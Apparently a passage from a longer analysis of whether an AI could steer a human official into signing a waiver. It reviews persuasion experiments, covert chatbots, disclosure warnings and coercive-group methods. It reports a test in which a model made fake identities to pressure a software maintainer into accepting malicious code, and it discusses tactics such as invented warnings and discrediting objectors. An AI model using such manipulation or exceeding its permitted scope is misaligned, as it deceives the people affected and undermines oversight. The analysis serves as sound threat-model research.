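In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 rated the policy positions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months, when participants received a new £1 and chose again.

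Most of the change in opinion from a conversation with an AI seems to disappear within weeks, but a small part lasts for a long time. In earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If 40% of the remaining effect had survived each month, about 0.01% would have been left after ten months, but in the expert contests about 14% was left. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and issues.

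If an AI needed only an official's signature by Friday, it would matter little that the effect fades, but an AI that needed a lasting ally would have to keep renewing it. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survived until the next one, the shift would settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before it. Further conversations would maintain the shift at that level, as continued pressure did in the worked example of feedback, but would not increase it.

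In reality, the second conversation might add less than the first, because the official would already have heard the best arguments. It might also add more, if the official had come to trust the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the open questions.

Other sources can make the effect fade faster. When Costello and colleagues followed the false arguments for a conspiracy theory with a correction, the increase in belief went away. An AI trying to create a lasting false belief would therefore benefit from controlling what else the person reads and whom they talk to, but an AI that exchanges emails with an official controls very little of that.

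### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all these experiments, the participants had agreed to a conversation about the subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment that comes closer to ordinary life. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and assigned them at random to one of three groups:

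- The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group had the same chatbot without this modification.
- The third group had the unmodified chatbot and afterwards held one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of views between people. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

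The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong point about mass politics, since people use chatbots mostly for their own purposes, few of which involve economic policy.

It is harder to tell from this result how well a determined manipulator would do, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. If the subject arose with only 9% of participants, and the covert argument moved each of them as far as the open conversation did, the average effect over the whole group would be 0.09 × 0.36, or about 0.03, which is what the researchers found. In that case the chatbot lacked opportunities, and an AI that could steer the conversation towards its subject might do far better. If the subject arose with everyone, covert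 argument would be about a tenth as strong as open argument, and more opportunities would help much less.

Timing could also explain part of the gap. The effect of an argument from the first week had most of the eight weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end.

A shopping experiment removed the problem of opportunity, because participants came to the AI for advice about what it was promoting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

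When participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, 61.2% did, and 55.5% still did when a label and a warning disclosed the promotion. Five models, from American and Chinese developers, were about equally persuasive.

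The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its purpose. When the researchers told it to conceal that it was promoting anything, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, about 20 points above chance. That is half of what the chatbot gained when it could promote freely. But about 15% of participants reported some kind of steering when the chatbot tried to hide it, compared with about 22% when it persuaded freely. An AI that must stay hidden from the official faces the same trade-off between pushing harder and attracting less suspicion.

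The 61% success rate is one of the highest in these experiments, but the task was unusually easy in two ways. The chatbot succeeded if the reader chose any sponsored book, so it could look for one that suited the reader, whereas the energy official has only one waiver to sign. The participants also cared little about the outcome. In every condition, more than 60% of them gave up the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead. Steering someone between books they value at less than a dollar is much easier than steering a regulator away from a refusal.

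The Zurich researchers' covert study on Reddit took place in a real forum, but it is less informative than its notoriety suggests. It ran for four months on a board where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released. The AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them and cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in 75%. Human users' comments relied more on personal experience and less on appeals to authority.

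Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. If all 33 accounts fell in that range, between 13% and 26% of the comments earned a delta. The comments came from several models under three conditions, one of which gave the AI guesses about the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics based on earlier posts. The released archive doesn't record which comment came from which model or condition, so nobody outside the original team can use it to tell whether the personal information helped. A delta also doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted.

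The archive also contains almost no evidence about feedback steering. The 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so in nearly every case the AI posted once and never replied to the answer. The system drafted sixteen comments for each post and had a language model choose among them, which is another example of a general forecast of what people find convincing. Unlike the official, the users had come to the board to have their opinions challenged.

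### Why the effect is hard to see outside experiments

Tadepalli asks why, if AI is so persuasive in experiments, nobody can find its effects in the world. The evidence includes failed influence operations, campaign chatbots that few voters answered, and the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns in those elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had won many votes, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

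This is weak evidence about conversation. An advertisement made with AI can't answer the viewer. A four-point polling error can have many causes and could hide a real effect of half a point in either direction. The chatbots that texted voters are a better test, but CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns as using them to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

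*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) helps to answer Tadepalli's question by dividing persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first *receive* a message and then *accept* it. If a share *r* of the people contacted receive the message, and receiving it raises support among them by *a* points, support among everyone contacted rises by *r* × *a* points. Experiments with paid volunteers measure *a* while keeping *r* close to 1.

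In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot. If all of them were as open to persuasion as the participants in the eight-week study, where an open conversation shifted answers to the yes-or-no question by 21 points, support among the voters contacted would rise by 0.017 × 21, or about 0.36 points. That is 36 extra supporters for every 10,000 people contacted, before any fading, which is too few for any poll to detect. If only those who stayed for an hour or more were persuaded, there would be 4 to 7. Large effects in experiments are therefore compatible with the missing effects in elections.

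Tadepalli gives a similar explanation, and adds that people who volunteer for such conversations probably hold their opinions less firmly and treat the AI as a trusted source. If so, *a* is also lower outside experiments than in them, and the estimates above are too high.

But *r* need not stay small. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, without a campaign contacting them. Chen, Kalla and Le worry that people will come to rely on AI systems for information about elections, and that whoever controls those systems could then influence them. The shopping experiment shows how much more an AI can influence people when they come to it with a question. Tadepalli's evidence is a good reason to doubt the influence of an AI that has to attract strangers' attention, but a much weaker reason when people already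 consult the AI.

The official's case depends less on *r* than an election does, because reading applications is part of the official's job. The main uncertainty in the official's case is *a*.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which the models had access to the live internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the most serious case involved a model that tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, whose job, like the official's, was to approve or refuse requests, in this case proposed changes to the software. The maintainer noticed that the code was malicious and refused it. The trade news site IT Brief UK reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions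 outside the permitted scope, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer had not volunteered to be persuaded, did not know that an AI was writing the messages, and had something to lose, so this case is closer to the energy official's than any of the experiments are. But it was a single attempt, by a model that was working on a technical task and had not been built to persuade. One refusal is statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. The maintainer could also read the code, a defence that social pressure could not remove. The official has a similar defence as long as the waiver can wait for the safety inspection.

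## What happens when people notice the attempt

The software maintainer who refused the AI's malicious code had noticed what was wrong with it. An energy official might also notice what the AI is doing. Suppose that a week of messages would move an unsuspecting official 12 points towards signing. A suspicious official might move only 6 points, not move at all, or move 4 points towards refusing. People would call all three "resistance", but they would affect an AI that steers by feedback very differently.

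In the worked example, the official moved one point for each unit of pressure and reached the target at a pressure of 13. If suspicion halves that response, the AI needs a pressure of 26, and the same rule takes ten corrections instead of four to cut the error to a sixteenth of its original size. The AI can still succeed if it has enough time and enough left to say. If suspicion removes the response, no amount of pressure works. If suspicion reverses the response, as with the official who turned against the waiver after the third message, each further push moves the person further from the target.

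### Reactance

*Reactance* is the motive to resist, or to do the opposite, when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). Suppose an official believes they are free to refuse a waiver. Telling the official "you have no choice but to sign" threatens that freedom. The official gets angry, thinks of arguments against the message, and then tries to restore the freedom, most directly by refusing, even if they would otherwise have been willing to sign. Brehm expected a stronger reaction when the freedom matters more and when the threat is more severe. Both conditions could easily hold for a regulator, whose job depends on being free to say no.

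Researchers usually measure reactance with questionnaires. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen, in *On the Nature of Reactance and its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005), treated it as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Participants rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. They also list the thoughts they had while reading it, and researchers count the unfavourable ones. Participants answer separate questions about whether the message seemed to threaten their freedom.

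Stephen Rains combined 20 studies with almost 5,000 participants in *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (2013), and the results fitted Dillard and Shen's mixture. His meta-analysis is better evidence about what reactance consists of than about how much it changes people's decisions. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with was contacting them about an issue they cared about. When the campaign openly aimed to change their mind instead of informing them, people rated it as more threatening to their freedom by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain on a scale from 1 to 7, about half of the typical spread between people. Their willingness to take part fell by only about 0.2 points, and the American fall could be due to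 chance. People can feel noticeably more threatened and still be almost as willing to talk, at least when the conversation is imaginary.

Reactance experiments often compare a forceful message with a gentle one. In a 1976 study, James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs in university toilets, and a stern order not to write on the walls attracted more graffiti than a polite request. Only a comparison with no sign would show whether the stern order increased graffiti. Similarly, a pushy message to the official may do worse than a tactful one and still do better than no message.

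### Persuasion knowledge and forewarning

People can also resist without feeling threatened. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) that people learn throughout their lives how others try to influence them, and use this knowledge to interpret what others do. Once someone recognises a tactic, its meaning changes for them. The official may enjoy the AI's compliments at first, but after noticing that each one comes just before a question about the waiver, will take a compliment as a sign that a request is coming.

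An official with this *persuasion knowledge* may stay calm and give the AI's claims less weight, check them, or let the AI keep talking to find out what it wants. The last response is a serious problem for feedback steering, because the official is then choosing replies for their own purposes, and those replies no longer show the official's real position.

People who know how persuasion works don't always use that knowledge when they need it. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motives when their attention was on something else. An overworked official may therefore miss a tactic that they would notice when less busy.

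*Forewarning* means telling people about a persuasion attempt before it happens. In a 1965 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears, teenagers heard a talk arguing that teenagers should not be allowed to drive. Those warned of the topic ten minutes earlier were less persuaded than those who had no warning, probably because they had time to think of replies. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), by Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn, reports two meta-analyses of this research. One found that after the warning but before the message, people often shifted slightly *towards* the position they expected to hear, mainly on topics that mattered little to them, perhaps because giving way early felt better than looking gullible later. The other found that after the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people.

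A warning can make people less resistant on minor issues, even though it generally protects them once they encounter the arguments. Most of the research on warnings used a fixed speech or text, so the persuader could not respond to the audience's suspicion.

### Whether resistance reverses the effect

The best-known evidence that persuasion can move people in the opposite direction comes from political misinformation. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles containing a misleading claim, some of which also included a correction. One correction explained that President Bush's tax cuts had not increased government revenue. Among conservatives, the share who believed that the cuts had increased revenue was 36% without the correction and 67% with it. Researchers called this the *backfire effect*. Another correction, about a supposed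 ban on stem cell research, had no clear effect on liberals.

Each of these experiments had fewer than 200 students, only some of whom were conservatives. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that none backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock also found no backlash in three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues reported in 2022 that apparent backfires mostly occurred on questions that people answer inconsistently from one time to the next, which suggests that many were measurement noise. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire effects are rare, and that it is a bigger problem that the benefits of corrections fade.

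This is good evidence that people seldom become more opposed just because they hear an unwelcome argument, so the official's leaning towards refusal is not enough to make the AI's arguments backfire. But the experiments tested honest corrections from sources with no hidden purpose. They are weak evidence about an official who discovers that the AI invented a warning from the minister's office. That official has learned that the AI deceives people, and may reasonably treat its other claims as evidence against the waiver.

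### Warning people about an AI persuader

Three papers from 2026 report four experiments on what happens when people learn something about a persuasive AI just before talking to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

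In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the AI would take.

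*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a persuader that sided with expert opinion. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and had instructions not to fabricate evidence. One group first read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and the strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

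| What participants learned first | Study | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected (13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label) |
| The chatbot is an AI, and what its instructions are | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Halved (6.3 points, against 12.6) |
| Language models can have instructions to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Down 46% |
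| AI systems can be biased | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (strong version) | DiGiuseppe and Robison | Down 28% |

The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. Of the participants who saw no label, 98% still recognised that they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. The instructions did tell people something new, and those who read them scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge than people who saw only the label, and 0.49 points higher on a scale of arguing back. Their anger was only 0.13 points higher, which could be due to chance, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group.

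This pattern fits the persuasion knowledge model better than reactance, which should involve anger. DiGiuseppe and Robison found something similar in their transcripts. People who read the strong version of the bias warning stayed engaged, wrote more and argued more, and were not clearly more dismissive. The low stakes may partly explain the lack of anger, since nobody in these experiments stood to lose a job over the outcome.

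The content of a warning seems to matter more than how specific it is. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, naming the side the AI would take had no significant effect beyond that of the general warning. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution about bias had no detectable effect. One explanation is that people treat an adviser who may be mistaken differently from one who may have an aim. The studies used different topics and models, so they can't settle this. If the explanation is right, the official may only need to suspect that the AI has a plan, without working out what it is.

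### How much influence survives

The two most effective kinds of warning cut the AI's effect by about half. That average includes the roughly one-fifth of people shown the chatbot's instructions who could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure cut the shift by about 8.6 points among those who took it in. If those people would otherwise have moved as far as everyone else, only about a third of the effect remained among them.

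Even that may be too high. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand included a group that chatted about something neutral, so they measured shifts by comparing people's answers before and after the conversation. Some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice, or from extreme answers drifting back towards the middle. If 3 of the 12.6 points had nothing to do with persuasion, the disclosure cut the real effect from 9.6 points to 3.3, or by about two thirds. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

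However, people read these warnings immediately before a short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the effect may weaken as people get used to the warnings. An official who reads a warning on Monday and exchanges messages until Friday may forget about it by Wednesday.

When an AI needs a person to make a decision, a warning can reduce its success by more than the average shift in belief suggests. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that 34.4% of people completely abandoned their misconception without a warning, and 22.1% did with the strong warning. That is a fall of more than a third, compared with 28% for the average shift. But the warning would do little to hinder an AI that needed to persuade only one person and could approach many. If attempts were independent and succeeded at these rates, the AI would need to approach 12 people instead of 8 for a 95% chance of at least one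 success.

None of the warnings reversed the effect on average. Some warned people almost certainly moved away from the chatbot's position, because answers varied by about 19 points around what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's model predicted. But the experiment can't distinguish people who reacted against the chatbot from people who answered carelessly. There is good evidence that noticing reduces an AI's influence, but this experiment provides no evidence that it typically makes the influence negative.

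Warnings also reduce the influence of an AI that is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the consensus among economists, and warning people that it was politically biased left more of them holding a misconception. A manipulator could exploit this by warning the official, accurately or not, that the engineers who object to the waiver have an agenda.

Disclosure had much less effect in the shopping experiment described earlier, where a label and a warning reduced the chatbot's success in promoting sponsored books by only about a seventh. Shoppers probably expect a shop to promote its stock, and most of them cared little which book they got.

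### Whether people notice at all

In the warning experiments, the researchers alerted participants to the manipulation, but nobody will show the official the AI's instructions. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely detected a chatbot's manipulative turns but complied less after a well-timed warning. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people whose AI promoted a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than people whose AI argued against the theory rated theirs, and they also reported more trust in AI. People who are being misled may not feel that anything is wrong.

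Knowing that the other party is an AI may even lower people's guard. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that argued against their view. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. People in pilot studies thought an AI would be hard to persuade because it had either no real opinions or fixed ones, so they saw little point in arguing with it. A study by Tormala and Lu, summarised by Stanford (2025), also found people more open to opposing messages that they believed came from an AI, partly because they thought an AI was less intent on persuading them.

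Other studies found no such difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuasion did not depend on whether people thought their adviser was an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that AI conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised the AI. We cannot use Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label to decide between these results, because nearly everyone in their experiment already knew that the chatbot was an AI. The topic may explain the difference. People discussing when to exercise may drop the subject if arguing seems pointless, while people defending a conspiracy theory have a factual claim to argue about.

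If Tomaino is right, an official who stays silent because they see no point in arguing with a machine gives the AI little feedback, but may also be easier to persuade.

Training can make people more alert. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one being trained. Their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI were 42% lower than those of a control group. If half of the control group gave in, about 37% of the trained group would have.

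### Reading resistance as a signal

Defenders of the feedback reply can argue that all these experiments understate what a capable persuader could do after someone becomes suspicious, because it could use the person's resistance to adjust its approach. If the official starts to argue back, the AI can apply less pressure, concede a point, or stop mentioning the waiver for a day. The warning experiments do not show whether this would work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately kept their chatbot from knowing which notice a participant had seen, so that it would behave the same way with everyone. It could respond to what people wrote, but they instructed it to keep supplying facts rather than to look for suspicion and ease off. Orchinik and Rand did not test such a persuader either, nor did DiGiuseppe and Robison.

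A direct test would give half of the warned participants a chatbot that changes its approach when they show signs of resistance, and the other half one that doesn't. If the first chatbot recovered most of the lost effect, noticing would be a much weaker defence than it looks now.

There are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would recover most of the influence it loses when people notice the attempt. One is that much of the resistance is hard to see. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched participants' messages for phrases of open disagreement, such as "not convinced", and found them among 15.5% of the people who had read the chatbot's instructions and 7.1% of those who saw no notice. So about five in six of the first group never openly disagreed in these terms, although the group as a whole moved only half as far. Many presumably disagreed silently. A capable AI could detect subtler signs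 than a list of phrases does, but not from an official who only writes "received, thank you".

A chatbot that eases off its arguments also loses part of what made it persuasive, because AI persuaders seem to do well largely by supplying a lot of information quickly. Softer approaches, such as listening before arguing, did no better than direct argument in the experiments described earlier. Those participants had not been warned, however, and a gentle approach might work better on someone who is already suspicious.

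In the shopping experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot pushed openly and a notice disclosed the promotion, compared with 40.7% when the chatbot concealed its purpose. This suggests that a persuader in that position would do better to accept some suspicion than to soften its pitch to avoid it. The official's case is probably different, because a suspicious regulator can do more than discount a recommendation.

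Present AI systems sometimes push harder when challenged instead of easing off. MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a language model defends its answer with escalating rhetoric when a person checks its work. According to Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers who studied it, the person may be persuaded or may just be worn down into accepting the output. This is a failure of human oversight, and it also shows that meeting resistance with more pressure can work on someone who has to keep dealing with the AI.

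Easing off can work only while the conversation continues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds, and they acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot or leave sooner. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, openly persuasive outreach also made people more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. An official who calls the minister's office on Wednesday and learns that the warning was invented may not open the AI's next message, however tactful it is. If the official doesn't find out until after signing on Friday, the discovery helps only if the regulator can still withdraw the waiver.

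## How coercive groups steer members without predicting them

One phone call to the minister's office would expose the AI's invented warning. Prisons and some closed religious groups can prevent such calls because they control whom a person talks to and what that person hears. They also put everyone through much the same routine without first working out how each person will respond, so their record is the best human evidence on whether steering works without predicting each person.

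The most closely studied example is *thought reform*, a programme of political re-education that the Chinese Communist Party ran in villages, schools, factories and prisons after it took power in 1949. The journalist Edward Hunter, author of *Brainwashing in Red China* (1951), introduced the word "brainwashing" for it. The prisons used hunger, chains and threats of death as well as talk. An AI exchanging messages with the official cannot use such coercion, so it would have far less control over the official than the prisons had over their targets.

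### Milieu control and seven related themes

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, drew on interviews with Westerners whom China had expelled and Chinese people who had left. He listed eight themes of such an environment. The most basic is *milieu control*, the control of a person's surroundings and communication, including everything they see, hear, read, write and say. The other seven depend on it:

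- *Mystical manipulation*: the organisers provoke feelings and behaviour in ways that make them seem spontaneous.
- *The demand for purity*: people feel guilt and shame for falling short of a standard that nobody can meet.
- *The cult of confession*: people must keep revealing their past, their thoughts and their faults.
- *Sacred science*: nobody may question the doctrine, which also claims scientific certainty.
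- *Loading the language*: stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" cut off thought about difficult questions.
- *Doctrine over person*: when someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way.
- *The dispensing of existence*: the group decides who counts as one of "the people" and who has no right to exist.

Several of these themes function like parts of a feedback controller, though Lifton does not use the language of control theory. Confession shows the group the person's current state. The demand for purity sets a target that nobody reaches, so there is always an error to correct. Fixed doctrine and stock phrases limit what the person can say in reply.

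### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners of war as they came home from Korea in 1953 and later studied American civilians who had been in Chinese prisons. Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) based *Coercive Persuasion* partly on interviews with 15 people. They looked for people who had experienced the full force of thought reform, so their sample is better evidence of how the process worked than of how often it succeeded.

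Schein adopted a three-stage model from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Schein recalls in *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory* (2014) that the theories of attitude change available at the time seemed "trivial and superficial" compared with what had happened to the prisoners.

*Unfreezing* breaks down whatever holds a person's present beliefs in place. Schein's 1960 paper *Brainwashing* describes prisoners who ate and slept badly, answered to a number and could not send or receive letters. Their cellmates condemned everything they valued and would see them only as guilty criminals.

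In the *changing* stage, the prisoner looked for a way out and found it in a cellmate who seemed to have solved the same problem. By the cellmate's standards, ordinary acts were crimes. A letter about a trip through farmland, for example, was economic intelligence for the American enemy. The authorities wanted the prisoner to see his real past actions as criminal, not to invent a confession. When he began to see them that way, the abuse gave way to help and friendship.

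*Refreezing* makes the change last. Schein thought that new attitudes would survive release only if they fitted the person's other values and had support from people back home.

### Making the target do the predicting

A Western prisoner going through the full process usually shared a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. The cell's leader reported the Westerner's progress to the authorities and got advice on the next step. Because the prisoner was never alone, his cellmates soon noticed a change of mood or a half-hearted confession. Richard Ofshe and Margaret Singer, in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* (1986), identify similar methods in controlling organisations generally: members watching one another, reports to the organisation, and rewards and punishments.

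The authorities learned a great deal about each prisoner through autobiographies and long interrogations. But they learned it during the process, as an adaptive controller does, and did not need to know it before they started.

At first, the prisoners could not tell what they were supposed to confess. They offered a confession, their cellmates rejected it, and they tried again. Some rewrote their confessions half a dozen times or more. The interrogators only had to recognise a satisfactory confession, so they did not have to predict what a prisoner would eventually say.

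The prisoner therefore did much of the predicting. Lifton describes people who felt trapped and became "expert at anticipating environmental pressures". Predicting the group was easier than predicting the prisoners, because the group behaved consistently, was present all day and punished every wrong guess. The energy official has no such reason to work out what would please the AI.

Controlling people's surroundings also reduces how much the group has to predict. A group lacks requisite variety when it has fewer answers than people have objections. It can find more answers, which takes skill, or prevent some objections from arising so that the answers it has are enough. A prisoner who sees no outside newspapers can't cite them, and a recruit who never gets to talk to a sceptical friend won't raise that friend's doubts.

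Frequent contact has a similar effect. Suppose that old friends and habits pull a new member 1.4 points a week away from the group, on the scale of the worked example, and that each correction halves the remaining error. With weekly meetings, the error settles at 2.8 points just before each meeting. With daily meetings, the pull between corrections is only 0.2 points, and the error settles at 0.4. If the group also halves the member's outside contact, the error settles at 0.2, and the group still doesn't need to know what the friends will say.

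A group can also try many approaches at once. Schein thought that among several cellmates, at least one would see through any defence the prisoner tried, and at least one would probably be similar enough for the prisoner to identify with. If each of eight cellmates had an independent 20% chance of seeing through a particular excuse, the chance that at least one would is 83%, so no single cellmate needs much insight.

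Schein also cited experiments by Solomon Asch to argue that people can hardly resist the unanimous view of three or more others. This overstates Asch's results. When everyone else in a room gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, people went along with it about a third of the time, and about a quarter of them never did.

### When the readings go wrong

People in a group that punishes wrong answers learn to fake the right ones. Lifton found that repeated confession turned into a performance, and that people revealed lesser secrets to protect more important ones. In 1957, during the Hundred Flowers campaign, Chinese leaders encouraged intellectuals to criticise the party. They seem to have been as surprised as anyone by how much criticism they received. After years of compulsory confession, they had misjudged what people thought. An AI would face the same problem with an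 official who says whatever will end the conversation.

The party also corrected some errors in the wrong direction. Many intellectuals reacted to too much reform by becoming passive and withdrawn. According to Lifton, the party took this as a sign of too little reform and prescribed more, much as the AI in the worked example answered suspicion with extra pressure. Lifton estimated that thought reform was most effective around 1951 or 1952 and relied more on coercion and less on enthusiasm afterwards. Even so, the party still controlled what people said when it no longer knew what they believed, and those who had spoken out during the Hundred Flowers campaign recanted almost at once.

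### What the prisons and camps achieved

Chinese authorities arrested several hundred Western civilians, of whom perhaps 50 went through the full process. Schein counted a conversion as successful if the person still held Communist attitudes and repeated the confession after leaving China, and called this "a rare outcome". A successful conversion required both a predisposed prisoner and a highly effective prison. Almost all the successes came from one prison in Peking, partly because its staff were more skilled and motivated.

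Several of the Americans who came out under Communist influence later wondered how they could have believed what they had said. Others wavered, and some kept their new convictions. The first group resembled the official in the worked example, whose position shifted back once the AI stopped applying pressure.

The Chinese army used a milder version on several thousand prisoners of war in Korea. It separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, recruited informers, and delivered letters only if they were harmless or contained bad news. It then made the prisoners attend lectures, some so inaccurate that they undermined their own message. For example, one lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars.

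Of 7,140 Americans captured and interned in the Korean War, 4,418 returned home and 21 refused, or about one in 200 of those who survived to choose. Refusing to go home is a demanding test of conversion, because a man could accept some Communist ideas and still want to see his family. But Schein also found almost no ideological conversion among the prisoners, and called the indoctrination a "dramatic failure".

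The camps were better at getting prisoners to do things. Estimates of how many Americans collaborated at least once, for example by signing a peace petition or making a broadcast, range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts. Schein attributed most of the collaboration to the struggle to survive and to isolation. Men who could not trust one another had nobody to ask whether a petition was harmless, and they often did not realise how the Chinese would use it.

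These signatures resemble the official's waiver more closely than the conversions do. The camps got them without changing what most of the men believed or forecasting who would sign. But the camps controlled the men's food and medicine and cut them off from the kind of advice the official can get from the legal department.

### Recruits who could walk out

Members of the Unification Church, popularly known as Moonies, invited people to residential workshops but did not physically confine them. The Spectator's 1984 review of *The Making of a Moonie*, by the sociologist Eileen Barker, describes how members never left a guest alone and showered guests with flattering attention, such as a compliment on Barker's nose.

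Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% did not join, and that most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential converts had very similar results. Barker concluded that the movement's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

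Measured by whether a guest was a full-time member two years later, the workshops were 4% reliable. They probably caused nearly all of that 4%, since few of the guests would otherwise have joined. Defenders of the brainwashing theory therefore consider the figure impressive for so short a programme. They note that only about 1% of the audience came forward at Billy Graham's rallies, and those people then went back to their ordinary lives. A movement can grow at a 4% success rate if it keeps inviting strangers, but an AI that had to win over one particular official would fail 24 times out of 25 at that rate.

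Barker also found that a large majority of the first children to grow up in the movement had left it, so longer exposure did not guarantee loyalty either.

Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the movement. According to Barker, those kidnapped often went back more fanatical than before, consistent with reactance, and no longer trusted their parents. Controlling someone's surroundings can therefore backfire if the person sees it as an attack.

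### The dispute over "brainwashing"

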